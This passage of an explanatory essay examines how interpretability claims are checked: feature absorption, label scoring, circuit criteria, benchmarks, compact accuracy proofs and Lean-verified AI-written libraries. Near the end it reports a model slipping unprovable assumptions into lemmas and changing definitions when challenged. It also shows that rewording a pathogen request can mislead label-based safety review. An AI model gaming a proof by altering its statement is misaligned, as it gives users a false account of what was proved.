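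Feature 1085, which responds to the word "short", is active instead. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's does, but the feature is about five times as strong on this token, so it supplies a similar amount of information about the letter. Switching it off affected the model's spelling far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from feature 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

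Absorption happens because dictionary training rewards sparsity. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 per active feature, a dictionary has two ways to represent "short" without any reconstruction error:

| Active features | Loss |
|---|---|
| "Starts with S", plus "short" | 0.2 |
| One feature that combines both directions | 0.1 |

The combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the dictionary learned a version of the general feature that was inactive whenever the specific one was active.

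To measure absorption in real dictionaries, they trained an ordinary classifier, called a probe, to recognise first letters from the model's activations. They then looked for tokens that the probe gets right and the letter's own features miss, and on which one other feature does most of the work:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens with absorption}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

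Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher than the estimate, which leaves out cases where several features jointly cause the absorption or where the main feature is only weakly active.

Label scoring would seldom reveal the problem, because few test passages happen to contain the word "short". Finding a feature's gaps requires a list of all the cases it should cover. That list is easy to make for first letters but much harder for something like "references to authorities".

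### Good scores for random models

Heap and colleagues tested whether label scores can distinguish a trained model from one that has learned nothing. They randomized the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, keeping the same average and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the trained and randomized models, had Llama 3.1 70B label the features, and used fuzzing to score the labels of 100 features from each autoencoder.

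For the largest model, the scores from the random versions overlapped with those from the trained one, but the smallest trained models scored better than their random versions. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's usual numbers in the trained model with new random ones, and the scores fell almost to chance.

A random network can produce features that are easy to label, because it turns a given word into the same numbers every time. A feature can therefore respond to the word "release" and be correctly labeled "the word *release*". Features from the random models mostly responded to one token or a few and, unlike features from trained models, didn't become more varied in later layers. A high score is therefore evidence that the label describes when the feature is active, but not that the model learned a concept.

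Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the dictionary. In some versions they fixed the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. They compared these baselines with normal dictionaries:

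| Test | Normal dictionary | Restricted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version still leaves directions considerable room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, whereas two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions have a similarity near 0. The version's good scores therefore don't show that learning is unimportant, but they do show that a dictionary can get nearly full marks while most of each direction is arbitrary. That should worry anyone who wants to cite a particular direction.

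### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit claim covers more than a label does. It implies that certain parts of a model carry out a behaviour and that the other parts aren't needed. The original study of the "Mary" and "John" circuit in GPT-2 small used three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit on its own behaves like the whole model.
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes everything that contributes, even backups. To test this, researchers switch off the same parts in the circuit and in the whole model, and check that the two still behave alike.
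- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing it could do without.

Lan and colleagues write minimality as

$$F(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > F(M, C) \quad \text{for every } k \in C$$

where $F(M, C)$ is the difference in behaviour between the model $M$ and the circuit $C$. Removing any part $k$ should make the difference larger.

The criteria can conflict. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score for the right name, and head B is a backup that does the same only when A is off.

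| Claimed circuit | Its score | Its score with A off | Whole model's score with A off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A circuit containing only head A is faithful and minimal but incomplete, because removing A breaks the circuit while the whole model still works. A circuit containing both A and B is faithful and complete, but it fails the minimality formula because removing either head changes nothing. GPT-2 small has backup heads like these, so the original study used a looser rule, which includes a part in the circuit if removing it matters when some other parts are already off.

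### What "switching off" means

The result also depends on how researchers switch a part off. They can set its output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a different prompt. Suppose a head's output is always about 5, and a later layer relies on that 5 as a constant. Replacing the output with zero might reduce the logit difference from 3 to 0.5, while replacing it with the average changes nothing. The first experiment shows that the model needs the constant, and the second shows that the head carries no information about this prompt. Lan and colleagues warn that some replacements can produce misleading effects by pushing a model into states it never normally reaches. Seth and colleagues' refusal circuit did well with one kind of replacement and badly with another.

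Averaging over prompts can hide errors too. In this invented case the numbers are logit differences:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Circuit alone | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The circuit recovers 100% of the effect when results are averaged across prompts, but it is off by 2 on each prompt and doesn't favour the right answer on the second.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests more detailed claims about what information each part carries. Suppose someone claims that the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph represent only the state. The experimenter runs the Dallas prompt but gives those features the values they had on a prompt about Houston. If the claim is right, the model should still output *Austin*. The experimenter also gives the parts that supposedly don't matter values from random prompts. The experimenter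 makes all these replacements together, over many prompts, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

Vague claims pass this test too easily. If someone claims that every part of the model depends on the entire prompt, the experimenter can only replace each value with itself. This leaves the model's performance unchanged, so the claim passes without explaining anything.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

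Even if a circuit passes a test, other circuits may pass it too. In a 2025 paper cited by Lan and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues argue that several different circuits or descriptions can match the same behaviour equally well. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
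| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that detects when exactly one of A and B is true might compute "A or B" and rule out "A and B", or it might compute "only A" and "only B" and accept either. Both methods give the same outputs. Interventions inside the network could show which method it uses if it contained only one pair of intermediate values, but a large network might contain all four. In a practical example from Seth and colleagues' comparison, a discovery method produced a circuit that scored well without including any of the published heads.

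In another 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues propose treating interpretability as a statistical problem, in which researchers report their uncertainty and test an explanation against explicit alternatives. Lan and colleagues also cite Shi and colleagues, who treat circuits as hypotheses to test and note that high patching scores don't by themselves make a circuit well defined.

Researchers can compare a claimed circuit with random circuits of the same size. Suppose a researcher draws 999 random circuits and none matches the model as well as the claimed circuit does. If the claimed circuit were also a random draw, it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The results of such a comparison can be disappointing, as they were in Seth and colleagues' retraining experiment. But more than one circuit can beat random ones, so this test can't rule out the other explanations in the logic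 example.

### Benchmarks, and a check on them

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin, one of its developers, ran its tests five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. He used the variation in scores to calculate how much two autoencoders' scores must differ for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
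|---|---|---|
| Recognising a concept from five features (larger version) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears after switching off the features linked to gender. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the features for one concept damages the classifier for that concept more than the classifiers for other concepts. At some settings, scores on both tests fell as training continued, as if an untrained dictionary were better. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

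The remaining tests work best on dictionaries that differ greatly. Chanin also trained four variants that differed in a single setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and the label score wasn't one of them. Dictionary designers often compare variants as similar as these, so a published improvement may sometimes be due to chance.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from 16,384 features that they chose. The features overlap in a space of 768 dimensions, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. A dictionary trained on these activations can be checked against the features used to generate them.

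None of the five designs they tried recovered the features perfectly. The best reached an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.97. The classifiers had the advantage of labels, but the designs fell short even though the artificial data fit the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders exactly. The design that reconstructed activations best was poor at finding the features, so good reconstruction is weak evidence of a good dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more crowded data, 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, three of their four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. These percentages can't be compared with the F1 scores because the data and measures differ.

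Artificial data can also expose bad tests. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the known features, but the spurious correlation removal test ranked it below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The test of recognising concepts from a few features was much more reliable, with scores that generally rose with true quality. Label scoring, the test most relevant to Neuronpedia's labels, is among the hardest to validate. Chanin couldn't check it this way because an artificial feature has no meaning for a label to describe.

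For circuits, InterpBench provides partly artificial transformers with known circuits, so researchers can check whether a discovery method finds them. MIB, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, ranks interpretability methods on public leaderboards. Both evaluate methods, so a high rank makes a method's circuits more believable on average, but someone still has to test the particular circuit a later researcher wants to use.

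### AxBench and a reply

Another way to test a label is to strengthen the feature and check what the model writes. If the feature represents baseball, the model should write about baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models, taking the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0.

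The benchmark also measured detection, which means recognising whether a text contains the concept. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
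| SAE feature with the matching Neuronpedia label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | | 0.914 |

Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used examples to choose the feature, so the dictionaries often contained a feature that tracked the concept better than the one with the matching label. Counting words does about as well, however, which makes the improvement less impressive. The features chosen this way were also no better for steering. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor performance to the labels, which they say often focus too much on individual tokens.

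In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied with a different labelling method, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post and looked for the tag that matched best. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of features and tags.

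On several forums, the features Jørgensen and Hansen selected in Gemma 2 9B steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels did as badly as before. The choice of features accounts for some of the gain, because the selected features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. The way steering strength was chosen probably doesn't explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen say they chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one for all, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept in AxBench.

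The two results are compatible because AxBench sampled labels widely, while Jørgensen and Hansen looked for the best matches on popular topics. Some features behave as their labels describe, but a visitor who picks a Neuronpedia label at random can't assume that its feature will.

### What an entry has to pass

Neuronpedia's published steps for adding a dictionary to the SAELens registry and the website include none of these tests. Neuronpedia has a section for SAE evaluations, but a dictionary can appear on the site without good results. Labels can also be released before they are fully validated. In April 2026 Lin and colleagues released their labels for OpenAI's Python-only model with a helpful notice that the work hadn't been fully validated and that researchers should be careful with it. They also plan to run new kinds of sparse autoencoder on SynthSAEBench as SAELens adds them. That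 checks a design on artificial data, but dictionaries later trained with the design still need their own tests.

Different people would have to do the testing. The makers of a dictionary could run SAEBench and measure absorption before they submit it. Whoever generates the labels could score them, and whoever proposes a circuit, or people replicating the work, could run the faithfulness tests. Somebody would also have to set a pass mark, which Lean's kernel doesn't need. A pass mark for label scores alone might admit a dictionary trained on a random model. To prevent this, the makers could train a second dictionary on a randomised copy of the model and show that the original dictionary does better, which would roughly double the compute used for training.

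Steering every feature to test its label would take far too much computation. AxBench generated 140 responses per concept for each method, so testing 50 million labels this way would take 7 billion responses, each with three ratings. Testing the 100 features that a paper relies on would take 14,000. Requiring a test when somebody cites a feature would be more practical than requiring one when the feature enters the database.

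## Can an explanation of a model be proved?

A steering test or an ablation tries an explanation on a sample of inputs, so the next input may still contradict it. For some very small models, researchers have used an explanation to prove a theorem that covers every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed the method. Their theorems have the form

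$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{score}(M, x)\big] \ge b$$

where $M$ is a model with its trained weights, $x$ is a random input, and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In words, the model's accuracy is at least $b$.

Proving this with $b = 0$ is easy but useless. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy, but takes far too long for most models and requires no understanding of how they work. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to get a useful $b$ with much less computation.

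The proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that, for any model of the right design, a program never returns more than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on one model's weights. The record is usually much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

### The largest of four numbers

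Their example is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 such models from different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

Each model's attention head gives larger numbers more attention and copies whatever it attends to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as 37. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

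One proof relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For the input (17, 40, 5, 23), the 17 and the 5 both pull the output away from 40, and a mixture of the two can't pull it further than the worse one alone. It is therefore enough to check simpler inputs such as (17, 40, 17, 23) and (5, 40, 5, 23), which makes the number of cases proportional to $64^3$ instead of $64^4$. Shorter proofs avoid checking even these simpler inputs one by one by assuming the worst case for several parts of the model separately.

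| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | $2^{25}$, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about parts separately | $2^{21}$, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The averaging trick shows how understanding improves a bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on $y$, and the second also varies a little with something else:

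| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| $y = 1$ | 0 | 9 or 11 |
| $y = 2$ | 10 | −1 or 1 |

The sum is never below 9. But adding the smallest value in each column gives only 0 − 1 = −1, because the two minimums come from different values of $y$. We can fix this by moving the second part's average for each $y$ (10 and 0) into the first column. The first column is then 10 in both rows and the second is −1 or 1, so the bound is 10 − 1 = 9. This works well only when the second part depends mostly on $y$, which Gross and colleagues knew from studying the model.

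The savings are much larger for longer inputs. With 20 numbers instead of four, trying every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The proof with simplified inputs took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. The model's true accuracy is estimated at 99.5%.

The mathematical argument can also be reused, like a general theorem in mathlib that people apply to particular cases. Gross and colleagues applied their proof strategies to another 604 models with inputs of different lengths, and only had to rerun the computation.

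Some of the shorter proofs treat the head's attention scores as if they depended only on the size of each number. Proofs of the same kind gave tighter bounds for models that fitted this description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

### Two accounts of the same network

Lan and colleagues argue for auditing by citing the dispute about group operations, which involved a task of similar size. A network receives two ways of shuffling five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles, and so 14,400 ordered pairs. Networks with one hidden layer learn to do this almost perfectly.

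Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. The same method works for adding hours on a clock, where the matrices are rotations. Adding 3 and 4 means rotating by 90° and then by 120°, for a total of 210°. To test a candidate answer, we rotate back by its angle and calculate the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace equals $2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle left over. The right answer always has the largest trace, because no angle is left over. In this example, the trace is 2 for 7, about 1.73 for 8, and −2 for 1.

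For the card shuffles, traces from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only that part of the scores, the network's loss fell by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They concluded that neurons check where particular cards end up. In one of their examples, a neuron checks whether card 5 finishes in position 1. Suppose the shuffle done first moves card 5 to position $i$, and the next one moves whatever is in position $j$ to position 1. The neuron adds a number from each shuffle:

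$$(2i - 6) + (6 - 2j) = 2(i - j)$$

The sum is 0 exactly when $i = j$, which is when card 5 finishes in position 1. The neuron also outputs 0 for negative sums, so a second neuron, with the signs reversed, is needed to detect them. Twenty-five such checks, one for each card and position, are enough to identify any shuffle.

Stander and colleagues also explained why the traces fit so well. For the main set of matrices, the trace is one less than the number of cards that the candidate and the right answer put in the same position. A network that counted matching positions would therefore produce the same pattern of scores without multiplying any matrices.

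They then tested their account with interventions. As they had predicted, for example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both had no effect. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. These networks can't use Stander and colleagues' mechanism, which needs smaller groups within the main one, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has none. Each intervention still changed performance in the same direction as before. Passing the tests was therefore only weak evidence for the card-position account, although failing them could have refuted it.

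### What the third account proved

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier papers had missed. In the main case, it is a set of five arrows, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and every shuffle's matrix moves these arrows onto one another. With four cards, the arrows can point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Each shuffle's contribution to a neuron depends on where it sends one arrow, measured along a fixed direction.

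This makes both earlier accounts partly right. The contribution is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and it is the same for all shuffles that send the arrow to the same place, the pattern Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues proved that any contribution with both properties must have this arrow form. At least for single neurons, this result shows exactly how the two accounts are related, although Lan and colleagues call them incomparable.

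The earlier accounts didn't fully explain how the neurons work together. In the complete mechanism, the network needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of arrows. The main case has five arrows, so it needs at least 25 neurons. Another set of matrices of the same size needs at least ten arrows, and so at least 100 neurons, which would explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned it less often.

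To check their account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that turns it into a bound on accuracy:

1. Take a network's weights and a description of each neuron's role, and build an ideal network that follows the description exactly.
2. Calculate how far the ideal network's score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. This margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs because of the ideal network's symmetry, so one run is enough.
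3. For each input, calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs where the margin is larger than the limit.

If the margin is 10 and the limit is 6, the real network must answer correctly. If the limit is 12, the program doesn't count that input, even though the network may answer it correctly. A false description can't push the bound above the true accuracy, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the description, just as they don't have to trust the author of a proof that Lean's kernel has checked.

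Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks from different seeds and compared three ways of bounding their accuracy:

| Basis of the bound | Average bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Arrows | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Card positions | 0% | Not given |

The bound averaged 50.4% because it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues looked inside the networks and found that 45 departed from the arrow account, for instance because some pairs of arrows had no neuron. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. The failed proofs were useful because they showed which networks nobody yet understood. The account did worse on the group of 60 even shuffles of five cards, where 78% of the networks departed from it.

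The 0% for card positions doesn't refute that account. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. The speedup is less impressive than it looks, because the 0.75 seconds don't include the time needed to find the description. But the advantage should grow for larger groups, because the compute needed for the arrow program grows with the square of the number of shuffles, while the compute needed to try every input grows with the cube.

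### Why it is hard to scale up

No explanation matches a trained network exactly, and a proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. Suppose an explanation covers 100 parts of a model, and each is off by 0.1 in an unknown direction. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically total about 1. A proof still has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the model is almost certainly right, but the proof fails.

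Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer model. A simple approximation of the head's attention scores had a small error. But when they approximated the matrices behind those scores one at a time, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suggest that future work could use estimates that hold in typical cases, which would give up the guarantee.

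People also have to write the mathematical arguments by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck for larger models. It suggests using crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but have features that are shared across layers. These shared features should be easier to use in compact proofs than single-layer features.

Other recent work makes narrower claims, about a limited range of inputs or one part of the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits automatically and proves that they match the model throughout a region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this approach and compact proofs are still limited to small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention, such as that the same tokens keep receiving the most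 attention when the input changes slightly. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches certificates to mechanisms extracted from one transformer block at a time, with the aim of eventually combining them.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply formal verification to the sparse autoencoders and transcoders of real language models, including GPT-2. For an autoencoder, they prove that

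$$\|h - \text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

for every activation $h$ in a region meant to include the effects of replacing words with synonyms. This means that no single number in the reconstruction is off by more than $\delta$. For an autoencoder on layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical proven $\delta$ was below 1, but the errors were much larger in later layers. Retraining a layer 6 autoencoder with this test in mind reduced its proven limit by about 90%.

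Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest. The autoencoder may not be the cause, because GPT-2's own prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the one-word replacements. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, since current verifiers can't follow a whole region of inputs through the full model.

### Could Lean check such a proof?

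Gross and colleagues wrote their general argument as ordinary mathematics and ran the computation in separate software. The argument is about real numbers, but computers round their results. A complete proof would also have to bound the rounding error, and they leave that step to future work.

*TorchLean* (2026) provides much of what is needed to combine these parts. It is a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean 4, with support for both exact and rounded arithmetic. It can check certificates for bounds on a network's possible outputs. Graphics processors still do some calculations outside Lean, but the framework marks that boundary explicitly. In principle, someone could use it to state a bound on a model's accuracy as a Lean theorem, which later theorems could cite by name. Lean would record the dependency.

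### A theorem about behaviour is not a theorem about a label

That theorem would be about how often the model is right, not whether the head "attends to larger numbers" or a neuron "checks card 5". Those descriptions help people find a short proof, and a short proof with a tight bound is good evidence for them. But trying every input proves an even tighter bound without any explanation.

To prove that a label is right, someone would first have to define it formally. This is easy for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "Texas", because nobody has a formula that picks out all the text about Texas. Someone might be able to prove that a feature is active whenever the word "Texas" appears in a prompt of up to ten tokens. Readers would still have to decide whether that statement matches the label, just as they have to decide whether a formal statement in Lean matches Fermat's Last Theorem.

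For example, when Ladner and Althoff reworded a request about culturing a pathogen, the strongest features changed from ones labelled as being about pathogens to ones labelled as being about workplace culture. A small $\delta$ would guarantee that the autoencoder reconstructed the activation closely, but a safety reviewer who relied on the labels could still approve the request.

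## Can AI systems build on these tools as they build on mathlib?

Nobody can prove that a feature's label is right, so somebody has to judge it. AI agents can produce findings faster than people can review them, so unreviewed claims pile up. Mathematicians faced a similar surge in 2026, but they could use Lean to check the proofs, and by the end of the year AI systems had written formal libraries several times the size of mathlib.

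### Why a machine needs a library

In May 2026 OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The proof is short, but it relies on class field theory, a branch of number theory that mathlib didn't contain. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) compares two Lean versions of the proof. One assumes two results from class field theory and takes about 33,000 lines, while the other assumes only Lean's axioms and takes 1.2 million. By that comparison, about 97% of the longer version covers results number theorists already knew.

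Models have the same difficulty in other subjects. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. For each task, mathematicians wrote the target statement in Lean, and the model had to turn an ordinary written proof into a formal one, adding any definitions and lemmas that mathlib lacked. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether the model could build these missing definitions and lemmas.

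A correct proof doesn't automatically add to the library, though. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The proof is 13 million lines long, and people wrote only the line that states the theorem. Asher concedes that the code proves its prerequisites only in the special cases it needs, so the next project can't simply reuse them. The proof is also so large that Kevin Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling it, according to Xena, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Other people can repeat the check only if they have access to a similar machine.

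### Libraries without human reviewers

Buzzard (2026) had wondered about code like this months earlier in *sloplib*, a thread on the Lean users' forum. He imagined a copy of mathlib to which AI systems would add anything they could prove. Its proofs would be ten times too long and its definitions would lack the lemmas that make them convenient, but it would contain the theorems. He knew that most of mathlib's maintainers disliked the idea and admitted that he had no coherent argument against it. AI systems can't work on problems that can't yet be stated in Lean, and mathlib adds the necessary definitions slowly.

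Several people replied with concerns. Joseph Myers suspected that the waste in AI-written proofs would multiply. If each proof is ten times too long, uses ten times too many lemmas, and belongs to a theory that repeats itself ten times, the result is 1,000 times as long as it should be. Chris Birkbeck worried that someone who rewrote a machine's theorem to mathlib's standard might get no credit, because an AI had "already" proved it.

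Shreyas Srinivas gave the most useful reply for the comparison with interpretability. He had asked GPT-5.2 to formalise a well-known impossibility theorem about distributed computing. The model handled the definitions well, but then began adding very strong assumptions to lemmas it couldn't prove. When he objected, it moved the assumptions to other lemmas or changed the definitions. Newer models are far better at this, but a system that writes both the statement and the proof can still make the proof easier by changing the statement.

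Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin drafted rules for a machine-written library called "merely true". *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, quotes them in full. Under these rules, a program merges any contribution that compiles with no gaps and no new axioms, without human review. Contributors may rewrite or delete each other's work, and the only protection against vandals is that every account must belong to an identifiable person or organisation.

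Morrison said in February that they had never launched it. Two projects that people can use today add some review:

| Library | Who writes it | Review beyond compiling | When Lean or mathlib changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Merely true" (proposal) | Mostly AI | None | Maintainers delete every file that no longer compiles |
| Lean Pool's *lean-pool* | People and AI | Mathlib's linters, and a language model's opinion on fit and significance | Maintainers update the accepted projects |
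| Tau Ceti | AI | AI reviewers, using instructions that people write | AI workers repair the code before the update goes in |

Deleting broken files may be harsher than it looks in the table, because any file that imports a broken one also fails to compile. The blogger would rather keep the statements and mark their proofs as missing, so an AI could try to repair them.

Lean Pool has 406 projects and 14.9 million lines, but most of the projects are independent of one another, so it is closer to an archive than to mathlib. Tau Ceti is meant to be a single library whose parts fit together. People decide what it should cover and write instructions for the reviewers, who check for statements that are vacuously true or don't match the intended mathematics. Its organisers still don't trust AI-written definitions at first, but they expect trust to grow as later theorems use the definitions, much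 as it does in mathlib.

### Tags for a textbook, and 28,000 papers

Axiom Math released its largest library in November 2026. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the library, which has about 16 million lines of code and covers a 7,500-page online reference on algebraic geometry. Groups of AI agents translated and proved thousands of theorems in parallel.

The agents had unusually good material to work from. Johan de Jong started the Stacks Project in 2005, and hundreds of mathematicians have contributed. Every result had a permanent four-character tag, and every step of a proof pointed to the tags it depended on, long before Lean could check any of the text. In Axiom's version, a tag links each Lean declaration to the passage it formalises. If someone later renames the declaration, a reader can still use the tag to find the right passage. The tag doesn't guarantee that the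 declaration and the passage mean the same thing, so a person who doubts a definition has to compare them.

The history also suggests that a field can adopt the other two properties before it has a checker. De Jong and his collaborators did so with editorial rules. Interpretability researchers could also assign permanent tags to claims, as long as each tag came with the exact model and dictionary.

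Google DeepMind's collection of research papers translated into Lean became public in early December 2026. It covers 27,939 papers in mathematics and computer science, according to an outside count cited in Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026). Many of the papers rely on famous theorems that nobody has yet proved in Lean. The project adds these "megatheorems" as axioms and lists them in each paper's record, so readers can see which ones a result depends on. This is a weaker standard than mathlib's, but it gives readers far more information than an ordinary citation.

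Sometimes the AI found a counterexample instead of a proof. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a refutation of a key result was recorded for 1,109 of the papers, or about 4%. For example, some arguments in a paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum. A function such as $e^{-x}$ approaches 0 as $x$ grows but never reaches it, so the assumption can fail. The AI added the missing condition and proved the corrected version.

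The counterexamples don't prove that the 1,109 papers contain errors, because the AI may have mistranslated a statement and then refuted its own mistranslation, or the author may have left out a condition that every specialist takes for granted. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to verify whether the Lean statements match the papers. The kernel had checked the counterexamples when the project appeared, but nobody had contacted the papers' authors, who are best placed to interpret them.

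### Should mathematicians formalise everything now?

Asher thinks they can. He supports Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a coordinated project to formalise all known mathematics, which Lichtman estimates would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, or 4,000 times the size of mathlib. Asher argues that machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that they can build only on what is already formal. Each group now writes its own background material in incompatible forms. He would rather do this work once, in a public library where each concept has one definition.

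Seven mathematicians replied to such calls in October in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They share the goal but warn that a hasty attempt would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. One of their examples is a formal proof about sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as densely as possible. A human team was already writing the proof when the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish it. The team tried to clean up the company's code but found it more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and wrote their own version, still with plenty of help from AI.

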